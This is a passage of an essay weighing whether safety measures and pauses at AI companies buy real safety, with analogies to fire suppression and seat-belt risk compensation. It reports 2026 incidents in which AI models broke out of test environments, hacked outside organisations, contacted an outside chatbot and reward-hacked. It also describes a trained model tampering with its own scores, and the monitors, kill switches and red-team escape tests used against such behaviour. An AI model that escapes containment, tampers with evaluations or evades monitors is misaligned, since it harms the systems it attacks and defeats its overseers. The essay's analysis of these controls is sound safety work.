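Even severe burning can decrease overall. If suppression doubles the share of land that burns severely, the severely burned area still falls as long as the total burned area falls by more than half. A simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, found that one firefighting strategy cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent and another by only about 10 per cent. If the severe share doubled in both cases, the first strategy would reduce severe burning by 78 per cent and the second would increase it by 80 per cent.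 (This combines two different models, so it is only an illustration.)

The suppression paradox better matches Cappelen and colleagues' climber, whose chalk leads to a higher fall. But Kreider and colleagues kept the amount of fuel the same when they compared responses, so their results measure the bias towards severe fires, not whether preventing a small failure makes a later one larger. Their model also assumes, based on earlier research, that intense fires are harder to suppress. This makes the bias almost inevitable, and the simulation mainly estimates its size.

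A small fire also reduces later danger by burning fuel, whether or not anyone learns from it, but a small AI accident leaves AI just as capable unless people respond. Fires are easy to see, and society survives even very destructive ones, so foresters can compare many of them and change their methods. A public agency that gains nothing from letting fuel build up often makes the decisions about fire, whereas competing AI companies profit from greater capability. Foresters can also burn land deliberately in safe conditions. The closest equivalent in AI is provoking a failure in a confined system.

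### Safer cars and riskier driving

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features. The economist Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* reports that he found no fall in total deaths. He analysed trends in published death figures alongside economic and other variables, and concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the benefit to those inside.

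Behaviour has to change a lot to offset a safety measure completely. If a seat belt reduces the chance of dying in a crash by 20 per cent, drivers have to crash 25 per cent more often to cancel the benefit to themselves. If they crash 10 per cent more often, deaths inside cars still fall by 12 per cent. But the belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes may put them in more danger. A safety measure for AI could likewise protect the company that uses it while encouraging the company to take risks that fall on everyone else.

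Other researchers disputed Peltzman's result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving in time-series data, but the equipment's benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

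Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found that drivers responded to safety rules with enough riskier driving to weaken the rules' effect, but could not estimate the size of this response precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting but had relied on aggregate data, which cannot directly show how individual drivers behave. These studies make a partial offset plausible but give only weak support to the idea that riskier driving cancels the whole benefit.

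The offset may be larger among people who compete on speed. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, leaving the number of casualties unchanged. They responded more strongly to changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. AI companies resemble racing drivers more than commuters in that they gain by getting ahead of rivals. But unlike a racing driver, who risks his own life, an AI company also endangers people who never agreed to take part.

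Ordinary road traffic differs from AI in other ways too. Millions of drivers make separate decisions, most have little to gain commercially from going faster, and society survives every crash. Authorities count the deaths, so they can change a safety rule that does not work. Even with these records, economists still disagreed about the size of the effect decades later. Nobody has comparable records of how much AI companies speed up in response to safety measures.

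## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work on advanced models, in most cases after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. They restarted most of it within weeks. Nearly all the evidence about these pauses comes from the two companies, which had a commercial interest in looking careful because they were preparing to sell shares to the public.

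### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Before the attack, OpenAI had repaired a related security problem early that month and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

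Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff checked the jobs one by one before letting them resume. For two weeks OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued.

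Before restarting, OpenAI strengthened the barriers between its research jobs, its internal networks and the internet. It also extended its automated monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The new monitor checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the job. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, so a rival that skipped it could run more experiments on the same chips.

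The pause interrupted safety research too, because that work needs the same models and computers. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment jobs to its more secure systems first.

OpenAI delayed Astra over an obvious danger, then released it on 3 September once it judged the safeguards sufficient. It went ahead even though Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which is a less obvious problem. OpenAI's behaviour gives some support to the halt assumption behind Wei Dai's argument, that leaders wait when they can see a problem.

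### A second pause and a shelved release

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of its network traffic and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's barriers had failed again, but the company says the monitor watching the training run detected the incident.

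OpenAI responded by halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, a broader pause than the first. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connects this pause with different incidents, but TechSpot says that OpenAI's own report links it to the escape on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the dates fit TechSpot's account.

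During the pause, OpenAI tested its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from isolated research environments. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI then fixed these weaknesses. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

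When training resumed, OpenAI barred the models from the internet, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October, a day after OpenAI announced it and more than three weeks after it happened. Until the announcement, anyone relying on the company's public statements could have believed training was still paused. METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, had just said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

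In November OpenAI described a central stop system called Control Room. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model can respond. If staff or a monitor stop the job, Control Room denies permission, and the model stops responding within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it works again. OpenAI also requires an approved argument that a job is safe before a model may act as an agent in it.

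OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company had to weigh the model's greater ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November.

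OpenAI's release of a new version does not show that it had solved the problem. A week after the release, Exame summarised interviews in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some of their companies' unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. Some employees wanted to keep these models internal or stop training stronger ones. Neither company had adopted either policy for its whole next generation of models.

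The attack in July and the escape in September both happened during testing or training, so keeping an AI model inside the company would not have prevented them. This fits Gan's model, in which an advanced system remains dangerous while its developer withholds it, better than Bostrom's. However, the systems of 2026 were far from superhuman and did little lasting damage.

### What Anthropic stopped

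On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopping its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises).

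Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a similar one for training and designed it so that models would not learn to evade it. Outside testers had to agree to seal their environments, check them before each test and tell the model exactly what it was allowed to attack. By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted the cybersecurity tests and most of the training, but some high-risk environments stayed paused pending a manual review or a better classifier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes this pause as similar to OpenAI's, though apparently smaller.

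Anthropic had also slowed down twice that year before any of these incidents. In February it noticed signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were producing them faster than the company could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and repaired those before putting them back into use.

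Those precautions did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in its security work that spring, particularly those run by outside companies. In September, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Engineers at both companies fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but problems arose elsewhere.

This resembles Bowman's bumpers, except that in July the warning came from real attacks on other organisations instead of the developers' own audits.

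Public statements were also an unreliable guide to what the companies were doing. In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, it had disclosed a pause of several weeks that was mostly over, so some of its training had probably already stopped when it made that claim.

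### Promises to pause and calls for a slower pace

Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, but still paused some of its training six months later. The incidents evidently influenced its conduct more than the written policy did, although a binding promise might have led to a longer or broader pause.

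In July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed, and describes the statement as a call for more coordination on the pace of development. The number of signatures does not show what pace most AI researchers prefer, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

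In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

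Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is the familiar argument for saving a delay until researchers have more advanced systems to study, and Amodei thinks they now have them.

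He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

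In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believed developers could build it safely. But he now wanted the United States to make risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators compulsory. He also wanted a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

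Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this rule as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary.

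OpenAI's leaders also began to ask for limits, though none of their proposals committed the company to stopping. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November for restricting the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

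### Objections from both directions

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thought Amodei's plan put too much trust in regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expected large companies to write rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power but still wants governments to be able to slow AI down.

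Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objected in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the plan was too weak. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. American companies do not lead Chinese ones by many years, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an agreement.

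Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he hopes to gain a year or two. If the United States slowed down for that long, it would lose its whole lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which might have that effect. The more time he wants, the more he depends on those restrictions or on an agreement with China.

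In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to race towards superhuman AI to stay in the lead, which makes its rivals race as well. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify racing.

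A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 per cent if a rival does. Dropping out would then make a good outcome less likely. This is an argument against giving up the lead, but not against a pause that ends before a rival catches up. It also relies on Anthropic's own judgement of how careful it is, which outsiders have good reason to question.

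### How much time the slowdowns bought

The longest interruptions of known length lasted from 11 days to six weeks. AI normally gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it would make very little measurable progress in that time.

| Slowdown | Length | Normal growth in that time | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause | 2 weeks | 0.6 points | Smaller training runs and tests |
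| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 points | Security tests |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 1.7 points | Smaller-scale research |
| Amodei's proposal | 1 to 2 years | 15 to 30 points | Training at a slower pace |

The first three growth figures are upper limits on what each pause could have prevented, because the companies continued other work. Even 1.7 points is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score, so nobody could use the index to check whether these pauses had any effect. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. A one-year delay, the least that Amodei hopes for, would be almost 15 times as long.

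Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But in Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them once pretraining begins. Amodei accepts that this smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

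After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety research is exempt, so the rule addresses Carlsmith's fear that AI will speed up capability research before it speeds up safety work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that, according to METR, AI assistance was already making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

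The delay from such a rule can add up, because the wait starts again with each more capable model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He warns that all of these estimates are very uncertain.

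A short pause may still be worth much more than the time it adds, because a company can use it for safety and security work. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. If this work raised the catastrophe threshold by half a point (an invented figure), it would add 12 days at the current pace. That is at least four times the delay Lifland attributes to the later start.

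Rivals and the pausing companies kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. Customers hardly had to wait for new models, but the release dates reveal little about the pace of training, because a company may have trained these models before it slowed down. Later in November, Anthropic suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

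The longest delay of the year may have been unrelated to the summer's incidents. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay postponed public access, but Anthropic could still use the model internally.

### Whether the pauses made AI safer

OpenAI's tests seem to show a large improvement after its first pause. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, while the newer model, Astra, never did. When harmful cybersecurity requests used known tricks to get round the models' training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them and Sol refused 59 per cent.

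OpenAI attributes the improvement in alignment to several long-running projects rather than to the pause. Some of these projects changed the pretraining data, which means much of the work must have been done before July. AISI's own simulations also produced less favourable results for Astra. The pause more clearly improved OpenAI's monitoring and security. The monitoring then caught the September escape, which is the best evidence that any of the year's pauses prevented something worse.

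Anthropic has come closest to testing what would have happened without its precautions. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scores. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment supports Anthropic's view that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, and so that it was useful to find and repair them in April.

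Training a model on a concentrated selection of bad environments cannot show how useful the freeze was, because most environments in an ordinary training run would have been sound even without it. Anthropic might also have found the flaws without freezing its work, though more slowly.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has really paused. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were fake, an employee would probably expose it. Tech Trenches, which is generally scornful of Amodei's essay, found better evidence. Anthropic had already stated in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble. But nobody outside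 Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough to begin pretraining.

Embedded evaluators could help verify what happened during a pause. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices. With enough access, an evaluator could confirm when a pause began, which computers stopped and what the company changed before restarting, but it could not observe what would have happened without the pause.

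Researchers could try to measure the effect of pausing by comparing incidents at companies that paused with incidents at companies that did not. The comparison would work only if every company looked equally hard for incidents and reported what it found. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but the company did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the hacks. A company with few known incidents may be unusually careful or just slow to report them.
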